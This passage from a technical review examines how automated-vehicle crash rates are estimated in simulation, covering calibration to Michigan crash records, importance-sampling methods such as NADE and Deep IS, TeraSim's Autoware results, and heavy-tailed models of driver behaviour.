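Yan and colleagues simulated the Ann Arbor roundabout for about 15,000 hours. Each run began with a two-second clip of recorded traffic. New vehicles then arrived at random, at the rate recorded for each lane. A run lasted an hour unless a crash ended it. Using 1,000 processor cores, they needed about 24 minutes of computing per simulated hour.

| | Simulated | Recorded |
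|---|---|---|
| Crashes per 10,000 km | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| Kilometers per crash | 8,000 | 8,260 |

The rates differ by 3%, but the critic was tuned to the recorded rate, so enough tuning would guarantee a close match. The difference is also probably smaller than the uncertainty in the recorded rate, since even 500 recorded crashes would give a margin of error of about ±9% at 95% confidence.

The recorded crash rate, types and severities come from police reports for 2016 to 2020, but the simulator counts every overlap between two vehicles as a crash, however light. A simulation tuned to reported crashes therefore has too few contacts overall, or too many serious crashes, unless unreported crashes are rare.

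The distribution of crash types matched the records too, which also follows from the tuning. Severity is a better test because Yan and colleagues did not tune for it. They converted the change in each vehicle's speed during the impact into an injury level and found a distribution close to the one in the police reports. They also compared three simulated crashes with similar ones on video: a car that failed to yield on entering, one that drifted out of its lane and one that ran into a car waiting at the entrance.

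To show that the method could cover larger areas, the NeuralNDE study connected two of its models, one for a roundabout and one for a four-way stop, with roads where vehicles followed conventional driving rules. The "real" traffic in this test came from the SUMO simulator, so the test shows that NeuralNDE can copy another simulator across a small network, but not that it can reproduce human crashes there.

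### Drivers who overlook a neighbor

For city traffic, Liu and colleagues replaced the crash critic with a model of human error. At each step, every simulated driver has some probability of ignoring one of its six nearest neighbors for a set time. A driver who ignores the car alongside may change lanes into it, and one who ignores a car with the right of way may pull out in front of it. These errors produce dangerous cut-ins, red-light violations and roundabout conflicts without programmers scripting each one. The model also suits importance sampling because the probability of each error is explicit, and the accelerated tests built on it have an acceleration factor of 3,000.

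They then adjust the error probabilities to match crash records. Let R_k be the recorded frequency of crash type k, and A_ki the simulated frequency of that type caused by error i. Each error probability is multiplied by a factor I_i, chosen to

minimize Σ_k t_k, subject to −t_k ≤ Σ_i A_ki I_i − R_k ≤ t_k and 0.5 < I_i < 2

Here t_k is the remaining mismatch for type k. This is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that standard software solves quickly.

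Suppose each type of crash has a single cause, and a simulation gives six rear-end crashes and one sideswipe over some distance, while the records imply four and three. The factor for rear-end crashes is 4/6, or 0.67. The factor for sideswipes should be 3, but the limit holds it to 2. The next simulation gives about two sideswipes, and a factor of 1.5 completes the adjustment. An error probability that starts ten times too high needs at least four rounds.

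Liu and colleagues state that crash rates are proportional to error probabilities only locally, so they limit each step and rerun the simulation after it. Rerunning the simulation partly addresses the objection that some crashes need two simultaneous errors. A wrong assumption about proportionality would slow the search, but the final simulation could still match the records.

At the human crash rate, each calibration round takes about 100 million simulated miles to collect 300 crashes, unless it also uses accelerated sampling. More than one solution may also fit the crash records. If two driver errors both cause rear-end crashes, halving the rate of one and raising the rate of the other can give the same total. The records then can't show which error is more common, which matters because a vehicle under test might handle one much better than the other.

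### The match with Michigan records and the Autoware result

In the second part of the study, Liu and colleagues simulated Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, with six signalized intersections, three roundabouts and a 1,000-foot urban arterial. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 per million in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. The mix of crash types and locations closely matched Ann Arbor's records.

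They write that the similar crash rates confirm the fidelity of the simulation, but the agreement mostly shows that the calibration worked. The target, the state average, may have been too low. Mcity is a closed track with no ordinary traffic, so it has no crash record. The state average includes freeways and long rural roads, whereas the simulation consists largely of junctions with a 30 mph speed limit. At the Ann Arbor roundabout, the recorded rate is about 195 per million miles, 65 times the state average. That roundabout is unusually dangerous, and the rate counts only miles driven inside it, but a realistic rate for a route full of junctions is probably still well above the state average.

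If simulated drivers make errors too rarely, the estimated crash rate of any tested vehicle will be too low. The comparison with human drivers would be less affected, because raising all error probabilities would increase the crash rates of both the tested vehicle and the human drivers.

Liu and colleagues had no real-world data on traffic density, speeds or waiting times at traffic lights to compare with their simulation. The main evidence that the simulation is realistic is therefore its crash rate, which they tuned.

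They then tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system, over about 3,500 laps of the simulated route. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. They gave the system the exact positions of all objects instead of sensor data, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by perception errors. If the Michigan figure counts crashes instead of crash-involved vehicles, the human rate should be about 1.8 times as high, based on the national ratio of crash-involved vehicles to crashes, and Autoware's rate is about 570 times the human rate.

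Some of the crashes depended heavily on how often simulated drivers broke the rules. When drivers entered a roundabout without yielding, Autoware reacted only once they were in its path. It also got stuck in a small roundabout when a car encroached slightly on its path. Its developers fixed this second fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

The 2025 version of the study by Liu and colleagues gives the same crash rate. A separate test of 14 fixed scenarios had six passes in both versions, but the sets of passed scenarios differed. Autoware crashed in 14 of 46 cut-in cases in the 2025 version and passed all 36 in the 2026 version. These tests select cases by difficulty instead of weighting them by how often they occur, so their pass rates cannot replace a crash rate.

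### Crash reconstructions as a guide for generators

Crash records can also shape individual scenarios. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents CrashSim, which starts from ordinary city scenes in the nuScenes dataset. A vision-language model picks a plausible conflict based on the scene and national statistics on crash types. CrashSim then retrieves a similar real crash from a small library of trajectories reconstructed from the SHRP2 study and uses it to steer a diffusion model trained on normal traffic.

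Peng and colleagues divide a crash into four stages: forming an intention, becoming aware of the risk, responding to the emergency and colliding. In real crashes, vehicles increasingly braked as impact approached. Two earlier generators, Strive and LD-scene, mostly kept the other vehicle accelerating into the conflict, with little emergency response. CrashSim reproduced the braking more closely, and its mix of crash types was the closest to the real one.

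In simulations based on driver error, a driver who ignores a neighbor until impact never brakes, while many real drivers notice the danger late and brake hard. Late braking can turn a crash into a near miss or reduce its severity. Whether drivers in the Michigan simulation brake late depends on how long they ignore the neighbor, and calibrating to crash counts alone does not determine that duration.

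The researchers used CrashSim to create nuCrash, a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, and tested five driving planners on it. The set separated good planners from bad ones more clearly than the original scenes did. But it can't give a crash rate, because it covers what happens during a conflict, not how often conflicts occur. The retrieved crashes also steer the diffusion model, and no weights correct for the steering.

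### Two hazards with the same human crash rate

Calibration fixes how often human drivers crash in the simulation. A vehicle under test also needs the right number of hazards, and two very different simulations can have the same human crash rate:

| | Simulation A | Simulation B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 per 100,000 miles |
| Share in which a human driver crashes | 1% | 10% |
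| Human crash rate | 1 per million miles | 1 per million miles |
| Share in which the tested vehicle crashes | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Estimated crash rate of the tested vehicle | 1 per 2 million miles | 1 per 20 million miles |

The automated vehicle is twice as safe as a human driver in simulation A and twenty times as safe in simulation B. Both simulations pass a comparison with crash records.

The general relationship is simple. Let h(x) be the probability that a human driver crashes in hazard x, and a(x) the probability that the tested vehicle does. Then

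crash rate of the vehicle = human crash rate × average of a(x)/h(x) over human crashes

Crash records give the human crash rate and the kinds of hazards that lead to human crashes, but not h(x), because they leave out the hazards that drivers handled without crashing. The formula also omits hazards that human drivers always handle, such as the slight encroachment that stopped Autoware, since these never appear among human crashes.

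Calibration alone is enough if a(x)/h(x) is the same for every hazard. In the example, this would hold if the vehicle crashed in 0.5% of hazards in A and 5% in B, half the human rate in each. A constant ratio is plausible when a hazard is hard for physical reasons, such as a gap too short for any car to stop in. It is much less plausible when people crash because they were looking away, since a computer doesn't look away.

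The same ambiguity can arise within the human-error model, where a crash requires one driver to overlook a neighbor and the neighbor to fail to avoid the collision. If simulated neighbors failed to avoid collisions ten times as often as real drivers do, calibration would compensate by making oversights a tenth as frequent as they really are. The simulated human crash rate would be right, but the vehicle under test would encounter only a tenth as many oversights as on real roads.

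Even with an error of this size, Autoware's crash rate would remain dozens of times the human rate. For a vehicle close to human performance, the same error could change whether it appears safer or more dangerous than a human driver.

### The case for calibration

Liu and colleagues calibrate their model because driving logs contain too few dangerous events to estimate how often they occur. They take that frequency from crash statistics and studies of why drivers crash. Yan and colleagues add that separating crashes from normal driving lets them use the main network mainly to model how vehicles interact.

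The results from uncalibrated models support adjusting them to crash records. Two environments built from similar Michigan recordings gave crash rates that differed by a factor of 114 for what may have been the same controller, and NeuralNDE without its safety mapping network was wrong by several orders of magnitude. A tenfold uncertainty would be a large improvement on either. A simulation in which human drivers crash far too often is certainly wrong, so a correct one must at least match the human crash rate.

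Matching the number of crashes of each type also rules out simulations that have the right total but too many rear-end crashes and too few at junctions. Within each type, though, different hazards can still produce the same number of crashes. A given number of rear-end crashes can come from frequent mild braking by the car ahead or from rare violent braking, and an automated vehicle may respond very differently to the two.

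### What near misses could add

Crash records leave out near misses, which are hazards in which nobody crashed. Simulation A has 99 near misses for each human crash, and simulation B has nine. The 98 instrumented sedans in Ann Arbor drove about 1.3 million miles. Over that distance, A predicts about 133 hazards and B about 13, so even a rough count of hazards would distinguish them. Crashes recorded by the same cars could not, because both simulations predict only about 1.3.

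Yan and colleagues compared simulated and recorded near misses, mainly by post-encroachment time, the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and a conflicting vehicle reaching it. They divided the roundabout into 1.3 m squares and calculated these times from 100 hours of simulation. The simulated distribution closely matched the recorded one. Since they did not tune the critic to near misses, this match is better evidence for NeuralNDE than its crash rate is.

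They also compared distances between vehicles, counting only those below 10 m as near misses. Most of these cases were probably harmless, because cars queuing at a roundabout are usually closer than that. The extreme end of each distribution, such as post-encroachment times below half a second, is the informative part. Agreement over the whole distribution could hide a tenfold error there, as with the Hellinger distances for the action tables.

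In their 2026 study, Liu and colleagues compare the simulated crash rate, crash types and crash locations with police records, but they report no near-miss statistics for the simulated human drivers. Roadside sensors like those that recorded the Ann Arbor roundabout could supply near-miss data for other junctions, and TeraSim can compute the same measures from its own traffic.

Comparing how often hazards occur on the road and in simulation requires the same definition of a hazard in both. Warning systems, trained observers and braking thresholds produce different counts, and a near miss that a driver resolves by slowing down early may not look like one in the data. The crashes and near-crashes in SHRP2 and the 100-Car study could provide a first estimate of h(x), although only for the most common hazards. If near-miss counts or an extrapolation of extreme behavior, such as a power law, set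 the frequency of hazards, the human crash rate could again be used to test the simulation.

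## Making dangerous behavior more frequent and correcting for it

After fitting the nominal model, the tester has to choose the accelerated distribution, which determines how many runs the test takes. In theory this choice doesn't affect the estimated crash rate, but with a poor choice the test can miss a whole type of crash and still produce a narrow confidence interval.

### Searching for a good accelerated distribution

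The best accelerated distribution is the nominal model restricted to crashes:

q*(x) = f(x)/γ if x causes a crash, and 0 otherwise

Every test from q* would end in a crash with the same weight, γ, so a single run would give the exact crash probability. The formula for q* contains the unknown γ, so nobody can sample from it directly, but it can serve as a target. The cross-entropy method, which Zhao and colleagues used for cut-ins, searches a family of easily sampled distributions for the one closest to q*. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(q*/q) under q*. Minimizing this divergence amounts to fitting q to the crashes by maximum likelihood.

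For an exponential distribution, such as the one for inverse time to collision, only the mean has to be found:

1. Start from an exponential with a higher mean than the nominal one.
2. Simulate a batch of cut-ins and keep those that end in a crash.
3. Give each crash its weight w, computed with the current accelerated density.
4. Set the new mean to the weighted average of the crashes, Σwx/Σw.
5. Repeat with the new mean until it settles.

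Zhao and colleagues ran this search separately for low, medium and high speeds, with 500 cut-ins per batch for crashes and 100 for conflicts. For conflicts, the search raised the mean of 1/R by about 0.12 per meter, which is close to the value at the edge of the conflict zone (0.11 per meter, or 30 feet).

In the worked cut-in example, the nominal mean is 0.1 per second and a crash happens above 1, so the values that cause crashes average 1.1. The search therefore settles on a mean near 1.1, where the test needs about 1,280 runs, the same as with the mean of 1 chosen by hand. The test can't get close to the ideal of a single run because 60% of draws from this exponential fall below the crash threshold.

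The search can only learn from crashes that occur. At the rate implied by the lane-change study, 6.7 crashes per million cut-ins, only about one in 300 batches of 500 unaltered cut-ins would contain a crash. The starting distribution must therefore make dangerous cut-ins more frequent. If it favors one type of crash, other types may never appear in a batch, and the search will then make them even less likely to be sampled.

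### What the speed-ups are measured against

Zhao and colleagues report speed-ups of about 2,000 to 20,000, measured in miles:

| Event | Miles without acceleration | Accelerated miles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
| Moderate-to-fatal injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

Much of each ratio comes from skipping the road between cut-ins, because the accelerated miles include only the distance driven during simulated cut-ins, about 72 m each for conflicts. If a crash run covers about 100 m, the 4,020 miles correspond to about 65,000 runs, compared with 6.2 million unaltered cut-ins. Importance sampling would then account for a factor of about 95 in the crash speed-up.

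The ratios also leave out the runs used in the search. For conflicts, ten batches of 100 cut-ins add at least 1,000 runs to the 364 in the accelerated test itself. Counting them reduces the saving in runs from a factor of 16 to about 4. For crashes, the search is a much smaller share of the total runs.

The run counts in the 2016 car-following study give a speed-up of about 112,000. This ratio compares simulated runs with simulated runs, so it does not include any gain from skipping empty road. It is large mainly because crashes were very rare under the study's nominal model.

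A large speed-up can therefore mean that the nominal model has thin tails. Halving the mean in the worked example, from 0.1 to 0.05 per second, lowers the crash probability from e^(−10) to e^(−20). Plain simulation would then need about 47 billion runs and the accelerated test about 2,600, so the speed-up rises from about 1,600 to 18 million with the same sampling method.

### Criticality and the principal other vehicle

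In continuous traffic, the tester also has to decide which vehicle to alter, and when. The naturalistic and adversarial driving environment (NADE), which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes this decision at every time step. Liu and colleagues describe the calculation:

1. For each possible action u of each background vehicle, multiply its nominal probability P(u|s) in the current traffic state s by the estimated chance that it leads to a crash. The product V is the criticality of the maneuver.
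2. Add up V over all actions of a vehicle to get the vehicle's criticality C.
3. If C is zero for every vehicle, let all of them follow the nominal model.
4. Otherwise, make the vehicle with the highest C the principal other vehicle and draw its action from an altered distribution q. All other vehicles still follow the nominal model.

The estimated chance of a crash comes from a surrogate model that stands in for the vehicle under test. Liu and colleagues use a model of human driving as the surrogate because they treat the tested vehicle as a black box.

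Suppose the principal other vehicle has three possible actions, and the tester draws 10% of the time from the nominal model and 90% of the time in proportion to V. With invented probabilities, this gives:

| Action | Nominal probability | Chance of a crash | Share of criticality | Accelerated probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 0.9989 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 10 |
| Cut in | 0.001 | 0.1 | 98% | 0.882 | 0.0011 |
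| Brake hard | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 2% | 0.018 | 0.0057 |

Without the 10% share of nominal driving, the vehicle would never carry on as before, and the test would miss every crash that develops later from ordinary behavior at this step.

Because NADE alters only one vehicle per step, it can more easily increase the frequency of rare actions that happen in succession than of those that happen at once. If one driver cuts in and another fails to brake a few seconds later, each can be the principal other vehicle in turn. If a crash requires rare actions by two drivers in the same second, NADE makes only one of them more frequent, and the other stays as rare as in the nominal model.

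### Why altering few actions keeps the weights usable

Unaltered actions cancel out of the weight of a whole test, so only the ratios for the altered steps remain:

W = Π P(u|s) / q(u|s), over the altered steps

Yang and colleagues write the same idea as q(x) = q(x_c) p(x_−c), where x_c contains the critical actions and x_−c everything else.

The variance of the estimate depends on the average squared weight, which is the product of the average squared ratios for the independent draws. If the tester altered all of the roughly 800 random draws in a highway test, each with an average squared ratio of 1.1, the product would be 1.1^800, or about 10^33. The correct average would then depend on a few runs with enormous weights that would almost never occur. If the tester altered only three draws in the same way, the product would be 1.33.

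Even with few altered steps, the weight can grow large if the other driver behaves normally at those steps. In the three-action example, a driver who carries on as before at three critical steps brings the weight to 1,000. If a cut-in at the fourth then causes a crash, the weight falls to about 1.1, so that crash counts about as much as one in an unaccelerated test. Long tests with many critical steps therefore lose much of the benefit of acceleration unless the altered distribution keeps ordinary behavior likely.

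### The factor of 3,000

In both versions of their study, Liu and colleagues print the altered distribution as

q(u|s) = ε V(u|s)/C(s), with ε = 3,000

This is not a probability distribution. The values V/C sum to 1 over all actions, so the printed values of q sum to 3,000. The text of the 2026 version describes q as a weighted average of the nominal and the normalized criticality distributions. That is a different formula, q = εP + (1 − ε)V/C, in which ε must lie between 0 and 1.

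The 2025 version also gives a rule that does work. It multiplies the nominal probability p of each predicted collision by 3,000 and caps the result at 0.1 for intersections and 0.01 for other places. If the remaining probability goes to ordinary driving, the probabilities sum to 1 and the weights are easy to compute:

| Nominal probability p | Place | Amplified probability | Weight if the event occurs | Weight if it does not |
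|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | Anywhere | 0.003 | 0.00033 | 1.003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Intersection | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1.11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Elsewhere | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

This rule also keeps large weights from building up, because a quiet step multiplies the weight by at most 1.11. The caps stop the most common collision types from crowding out the others. Liu and colleagues introduced them because crashes are unevenly spread, with most at intersections and fewer than 10% at roundabouts.

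The method section of the 2026 version gives the faulty formula but omits the caps, so a reader could not reproduce the sampling from it. If the software used the capped rule, the misprint does not affect the results. If it drew actions from V/C but computed the weights from the printed formula, each altered step would make the weight 3,000 times too small. The average weight over all runs, including those without a crash, must be close to 1, so checking it would reveal this error.

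In either version, 3,000 is the factor by which the tester raises the probability of predicted collisions, not a measured saving in miles.

### TeraSim and its two estimates for Autoware

The sampling takes place in TeraSim, the group's open-source traffic simulator. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes each dangerous event, called an adversity, by a trigger condition, a behavior and a probability. For example, a rear-end adversity can be triggered when a vehicle comes within 20 m of one that is at least 5 m/s slower. The probability is calibrated to crash records and then increased during the test.

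Two such events combined in one recorded crash. A car cut in sharply ahead of a vehicle driven by Autoware, which braked to a stop and then pulled away very slowly. The driver behind failed to react and hit it. If the cut-in and the failure to react had each been made 3,000 times more likely, this crash would have a weight of about one in 9 million, before the small corrections for quiet steps.

Sun and colleagues put the speed-up of the method at 1,000 to 100,000, citing earlier studies by the group rather than a measurement in TeraSim. Their estimate for Autoware also differs from the one in the Liu and colleagues study of the same year:

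| | Sun and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test laps | About 6,000 | About 3,500 |
| Computing time | 936 hours | 936 hours |
| Autoware crashes per 1,000 miles | 4.16 | 3.01 |
| Human crashes per million miles | 1.86 | 3.00 |
| Ratio to the human rate | About 2,200 | About 1,000 |

The identical computing time suggests that both papers used the same runs but counted different laps as valid, although neither explains the difference. More than half of the change in the ratio comes from the human benchmark. Liu and colleagues exclude laps in which the simulation or the vehicle behaves abnormally, such as when the vehicle gets stuck. Excluding these laps can bias the estimate, because a vehicle that stops in traffic for no reason may be more likely to be hit from behind.

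Estimating a crash rate per mile requires weighting the miles as well as the crashes. Laps end at a crash, so accelerated laps are shorter on average than normal ones. If 40% of accelerated laps end halfway, the vehicle covers only 80% of the full distance, and dividing the weighted crashes by the unweighted miles would make the rate 25% too high.

### Adapting the tests to the vehicle

NADE works best when the surrogate crashes in the same situations as the vehicle under test. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, warn that NADE may underestimate the crash rate when the two crash in different situations. They combine several surrogates and adjust the share of each during testing so that the mixture behaves more like the real vehicle.

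Adjusting the shares requires an estimate of how likely each action is to make the real vehicle crash. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, can provide this estimate by treating each crash as a reward. But in normal traffic nearly every step brings no reward, so learning is extremely slow. Dense reinforcement learning removes the non-critical steps from the record, links the critical ones together and learns only from those. Members of the Michigan group published a version with deep neural networks in *Nature* in 2023, and Sun and colleagues use it in TeraSim to set how often adversities occur.

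In the 2024 version, a state counts as critical only if at least one surrogate predicts a possible crash from it. If the real vehicle fails in a state that every surrogate handles safely, the method discards that state before learning from it. Adding surrogates makes such omissions less likely but can't rule them out.

Another way to adapt is to leave the tests alone and adjust the results afterwards. Yang and colleagues did this in 2022 with control variates, which are quantities with a known average that fluctuate together with the estimate. If the tests come from a mixture q_α of several accelerated distributions q_j, then q_j/q_α − 1 averages exactly zero. The analyst can therefore subtract any multiple of it from the weighted results without changing their expected value:

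estimate = average of [I(x)w(x) − β(q_j(x)/q_α(x) − 1)]

A regression on the test results gives the β that removes the most noise. With ten surrogates and a ten-second test at ten steps per second, the regression would have 10^102 variables, far too many to fit. Yang and colleagues build the variables only from the critical steps and group the tests by how many critical steps they contain. For tests with three critical steps, there are about 1,000 variables. In simulated overtaking, the method made the evaluation about ten times faster than NADE alone. It only reduces noise, so it cannot account for crashes that the tests never produced.

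### Deep importance sampling

A tester can also let a neural network learn where the dangerous tests lie. Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, call their version Deep IS. It assumes that the nominal model is a multivariate normal distribution and works as follows:

1. Run an initial set of tests and label each one safe or dangerous.
2. Train a neural network to separate the two groups.
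3. Find the most probable dangerous test under the nominal model, exclude the region around it, and repeat until the whole dangerous set is covered.
4. Center a normal distribution on each point found, and draw new tests from the mixture.
5. Weight the results by the nominal density divided by the mixture density.

They tested it on an automated vehicle driving between a car that cuts in and one following closely behind. The nominal model uses 120 variables to describe the relative position and speed of the two cars over 15 steps of 0.6 seconds. They also tested a program that recognizes traffic signs by adding random noise to the images.

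| Method | Runs for the driving test | Estimate ÷ benchmark | Runs for traffic signs | Estimate ÷ benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 431,210 | 1 | 18.2 million | 1 |
| Deep IS | 178,832 | 1.01 | 418,983 | 1.02 |
| Upper bound | 32,044 | 5.33 | 118,370 | 14.26 |
| Upper bound, found in stages | 40,231 | 2.49 | 199,372 | 9.54 |

Deep IS reduced the number of runs by a factor of only 2.4 in the driving test. The factor was 43 for traffic signs and 659 in the rarest setting, although Arief and colleagues calculated the number of plain runs for that setting instead of carrying them out. The methods in the last two rows are deliberately cautious. They use fewer runs and, under certain assumptions about the shape of the dangerous set, avoid underestimating the risk, but their estimates are several times too high.

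The benchmark in the driving test is too imprecise to confirm that the close agreement holds to within 1%. It came from a million plain runs at a crash probability of about 2 in 100,000, which gives about 20 crashes and a standard error of roughly 22%.

The traffic-sign test also shows how accelerated testing can undersample some dangerous regions. Finding the first 100 dangerous points took 72 hours, and Arief and colleagues stopped there although many more remained. Any dangerous region far from those points would rarely appear in the tests.

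### Where the nominal model enters

NADE uses the nominal probability P both in the criticality, which determines the tests, and in the numerator of the weight. If real drivers brake hard ten times as often as the nominal model assumes, the tests will include hard braking too rarely. The weights correct for this because they divide by the probability that the tester actually used. But their numerator is still ten times too low, so each hard-braking crash counts for only a tenth of what it should.

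If a behavior has a nominal probability of zero, as braking harder than 4 m/s² does in the highway action tables, its criticality is also zero. NADE then never tests the behavior, and no weight can correct for its absence.

### Crashes that the tests miss

The weights also fail when the nominal model includes a type of crash that the accelerated distribution almost never produces. Suppose a vehicle's true crash probability is 10 per million runs, half from cut-ins, which are dangerous for the surrogate, and half from hard braking, which the surrogate handles safely. The tester makes cut-in crashes 1,000 times as frequent and leaves hard braking at its nominal rate. A test of 20,000 runs then produces, on average, 100 cut-in crashes, each with a weight of 0.001, and 0.1 braking crashes, each with a weight of 1.

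| Braking crashes in 20,000 runs | Chance | Estimate per million runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 5 |
| One | 9% | 55 |
| Two or more | 0.5% | 105 or more |

The estimate is unbiased, since its average over many repetitions is 10, the true value. But in nine out of ten tests it comes out at half that, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 6, and the results give no sign that anything is missing. Arief and colleagues warn that when failures are rare, underestimates are dangerous and extremely hard to detect.

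The accelerated density in this example is positive wherever the nominal model allows a crash, so that condition alone is not enough in practice. Crashes must also be frequent enough to occur in the available runs.

The lane-change study similarly undersamples cut-ins at very short range. Zhao and colleagues replace the Pareto distribution for 1/R with an exponential, whose tail falls much faster, and the search for crashes barely skews it. With invented Pareto parameters (shape 0.3, scale 0.02 and threshold 1/75) and an exponential with the same mean, range would contribute a factor of about 300,000 to the weight of a cut-in at one meter, and such a cut-in would practically never be drawn. This probably matters little for the crash rate, because at a given time to collision a shorter range means a lower closing speed and gentler braking.

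Including some tests from the unaltered model prevents extreme jumps in the estimate. If 10% of complete tests come from that model, no weight can exceed 10. Crashes that the altered model misses will still be rare in the tests, however. A single crash with a weight far above the others is a warning sign, and the tester should then amplify that type of crash and repeat the test instead of discarding the crash as an outlier.

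### What the convergence check can detect

The standard check for wrong weights and missed crashes compares accelerated with unaccelerated runs, so its precision is limited by that of the unaccelerated runs. In the lane-change study, the unaccelerated runs stopped after about 41 crashes, which gives their crash-rate estimate a standard error of about 16%. If the accelerated estimate is equally uncertain, the difference between the two has a standard error of about 22%, so an accelerated test that missed a fifth of all crashes would usually pass.

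The check also requires a long unaccelerated simulation, which is impractical for the vehicles that most need acceleration. It would be practical for a vehicle as unsafe as Autoware. At 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, 96 crashes take only about 32,000 simulated miles. However, the 2025 study reports only an accelerated estimate for Autoware.

For a safer vehicle, the tester can instead repeat the accelerated test with a different surrogate. The two estimates will differ if one surrogate misses hard-braking crashes and the other amplifies them, but if both miss the same crashes, the estimates will match and both be wrong.

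None of these comparisons tests the nominal model, because every run uses it.

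## How the assumed frequency of extreme behavior sets the crash rate

The recordings contain few of the extreme maneuvers that cause crashes, so how often those maneuvers occur in the nominal model depends largely on the form of distribution the tester chose. Two forms of distribution that fit the recordings about equally well can give crash rates that differ by a factor of ten or more.

### Exponential or Pareto

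For inverse time to collision, Zhao and colleagues chose an exponential over a Pareto that was within 0.23% of it in BIC. The worked cut-in example illustrates what such a choice can cost. Replace its exponential with a Pareto distribution that has the same mean of 0.1 per second, with shape 0.1 and scale 0.09. The probability of exceeding the crash threshold of 1 per second becomes

(1 + 0.1/0.09)^(−10), or about 57 in 100,000

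The exponential gives 4.5 in 100,000, so the Pareto raises the crash probability 12.5 times. In a sample of 173,692 cut-ins, the expected numbers are:

| Inverse time to collision | Cut-ins above it, exponential | Cut-ins above it, Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per second | 63,900 | 60,600 |
| 0.2 per second | 23,500 | 23,300 |
| 0.5 per second | 1,170 | 2,090 |
| 1 per second | 8 | 99 |

The two cumulative distributions never differ by more than 2.4 percentage points, so they would look nearly identical if plotted in full.

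If this Pareto were the true distribution, its BIC would be better than the exponential's by about 1,850 points, or 0.41%. A gap of 0.23% could come from a Pareto with a shape of about 0.075, which gives a crash probability eight times that of the exponential. The same gap could also come from a Pareto with a shape of −0.08, which has an upper limit and gives a crash probability nearly 1,000 times lower than the exponential's. The percentage alone therefore doesn't show whether the exponential overestimates or underestimates the crash rate.

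In this example, counting the cut-ins above 1 per second would show which distribution is correct, because the two predict very different counts, 8 and 99. Neither the count nor BIC helps in a small data set. With 500 cut-ins, both distributions predict fewer than one above the threshold, and BIC would on average favor the exponential even if the Pareto were correct.

### Where a good fit stops

Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, measured how far into the tail a fitted distribution remains accurate. They took ten-second trajectories from highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways, and predicted each car's path from its first two seconds. To make the predictions as accurate as possible, they trained the models only on closely matching situations and gave them each car's final lane. They counted how often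 a car left the region predicted to contain all but a fraction δ of the paths.

A fitted normal distribution was about right down to a δ of 1%. Below that, cars left the region far more often than predicted, and mixtures of two to four normals did no better. This also matters for the Gaussian mixtures for the Michigan cut-ins, because adding components improves the fit where there are observations, but beyond the last one the density still falls as fast as a normal distribution's.

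Cheng and colleagues also tried quantile regression, which assumes no particular shape for the distribution. Its accuracy improved in direct proportion to the amount of data. By extrapolation, reaching a δ of one in 100 million would take trillions of kilometers of recordings, while all US traffic in 2018 covered about 5 trillion kilometers. A tester who can't collect that much data has to assume something about the shape of the tail.

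Leaving out the largest input values causes more error when the inputs have heavier tails. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (Huang, Lam and Liu, 2024) shows this for sums of random variables. The result applies to driving because a car's change of speed over several seconds is a sum of many random changes. A rare total usually comes from many somewhat high inputs if they are normally distributed, but from a single enormous input if they follow a power law. In the power-law case, an estimate that leaves out the largest values therefore misses nearly all of the probability of a rare total.

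In one experiment, they removed the top 0.1% of each input and estimated a probability of about one in 100,000. The error was near 100% for the heaviest-tailed inputs. In another experiment, with ten inputs and a similar probability, 1,000 observations were enough for light-tailed inputs, but 100,000 were too few for power-law inputs. For heavy tails, they recommend collecting many more observations than one divided by the probability. The lane-change study implies a crash rate of 6.7 per million cut-ins, for which one divided by the probability is about 150,000. Zhao and colleagues had 173,692 observations, about 16% more.

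Dangerous drivers may also look ordinary in most of their data. *A Portfolio-Anchored Frequency-Severity Risk Index for Trip and Driver Assessment* (2026) compares motorway trips by one driver and finds that accelerations cluster more tightly around zero on the drowsy trip than on the normal one, so any difference in risk would have to come from the tails of the distribution.

### The shifted power law

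Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, propose a heavy-tailed distribution for how drivers deviate from their expected behavior. A neural network takes the last 2.4 seconds of traffic and predicts the mean and standard deviation of a car's acceleration 0.2 seconds later. The normalized residual is

r = (observed acceleration − predicted mean) / predicted standard deviation

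They assume that r has the same distribution in every traffic state. If δ is the probability that r exceeds x in magnitude, their formula is

x = a(δ^k − 1), which gives δ = (1 + x/a)^(1/k)

Here a is positive and k is negative. The distribution is the generalized Pareto applied to both sides of zero, with shape |k| and scale a|k|. The Pareto in the cut-in example corresponds to a = 0.9 and k = −0.1. The density has a simple formula, so a tester could use it to compute importance-sampling weights.

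The human data come from six highD locations and from CitySim, which covers two US intersections and a Chinese freeway. The "autonomous" data come from Waymo, Argoverse 2 and several datasets of cars with adaptive cruise control or similar driver assistance, so many of these vehicles automated only part of the driving. Across 27 fits, the average R² was above 0.97, and 18 of the fitted shape parameters were between 0.2 and 0.5, above the 0.1 in the cut-in example.

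Chen and colleagues compare the power law with three other distributions, using the share of observed residuals beyond five divided by the share that the model predicts. A ratio above 1 means that the model understates the tail. For the fit over the whole distribution, they report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where lower is better. The table gives averages for acceleration along the road:

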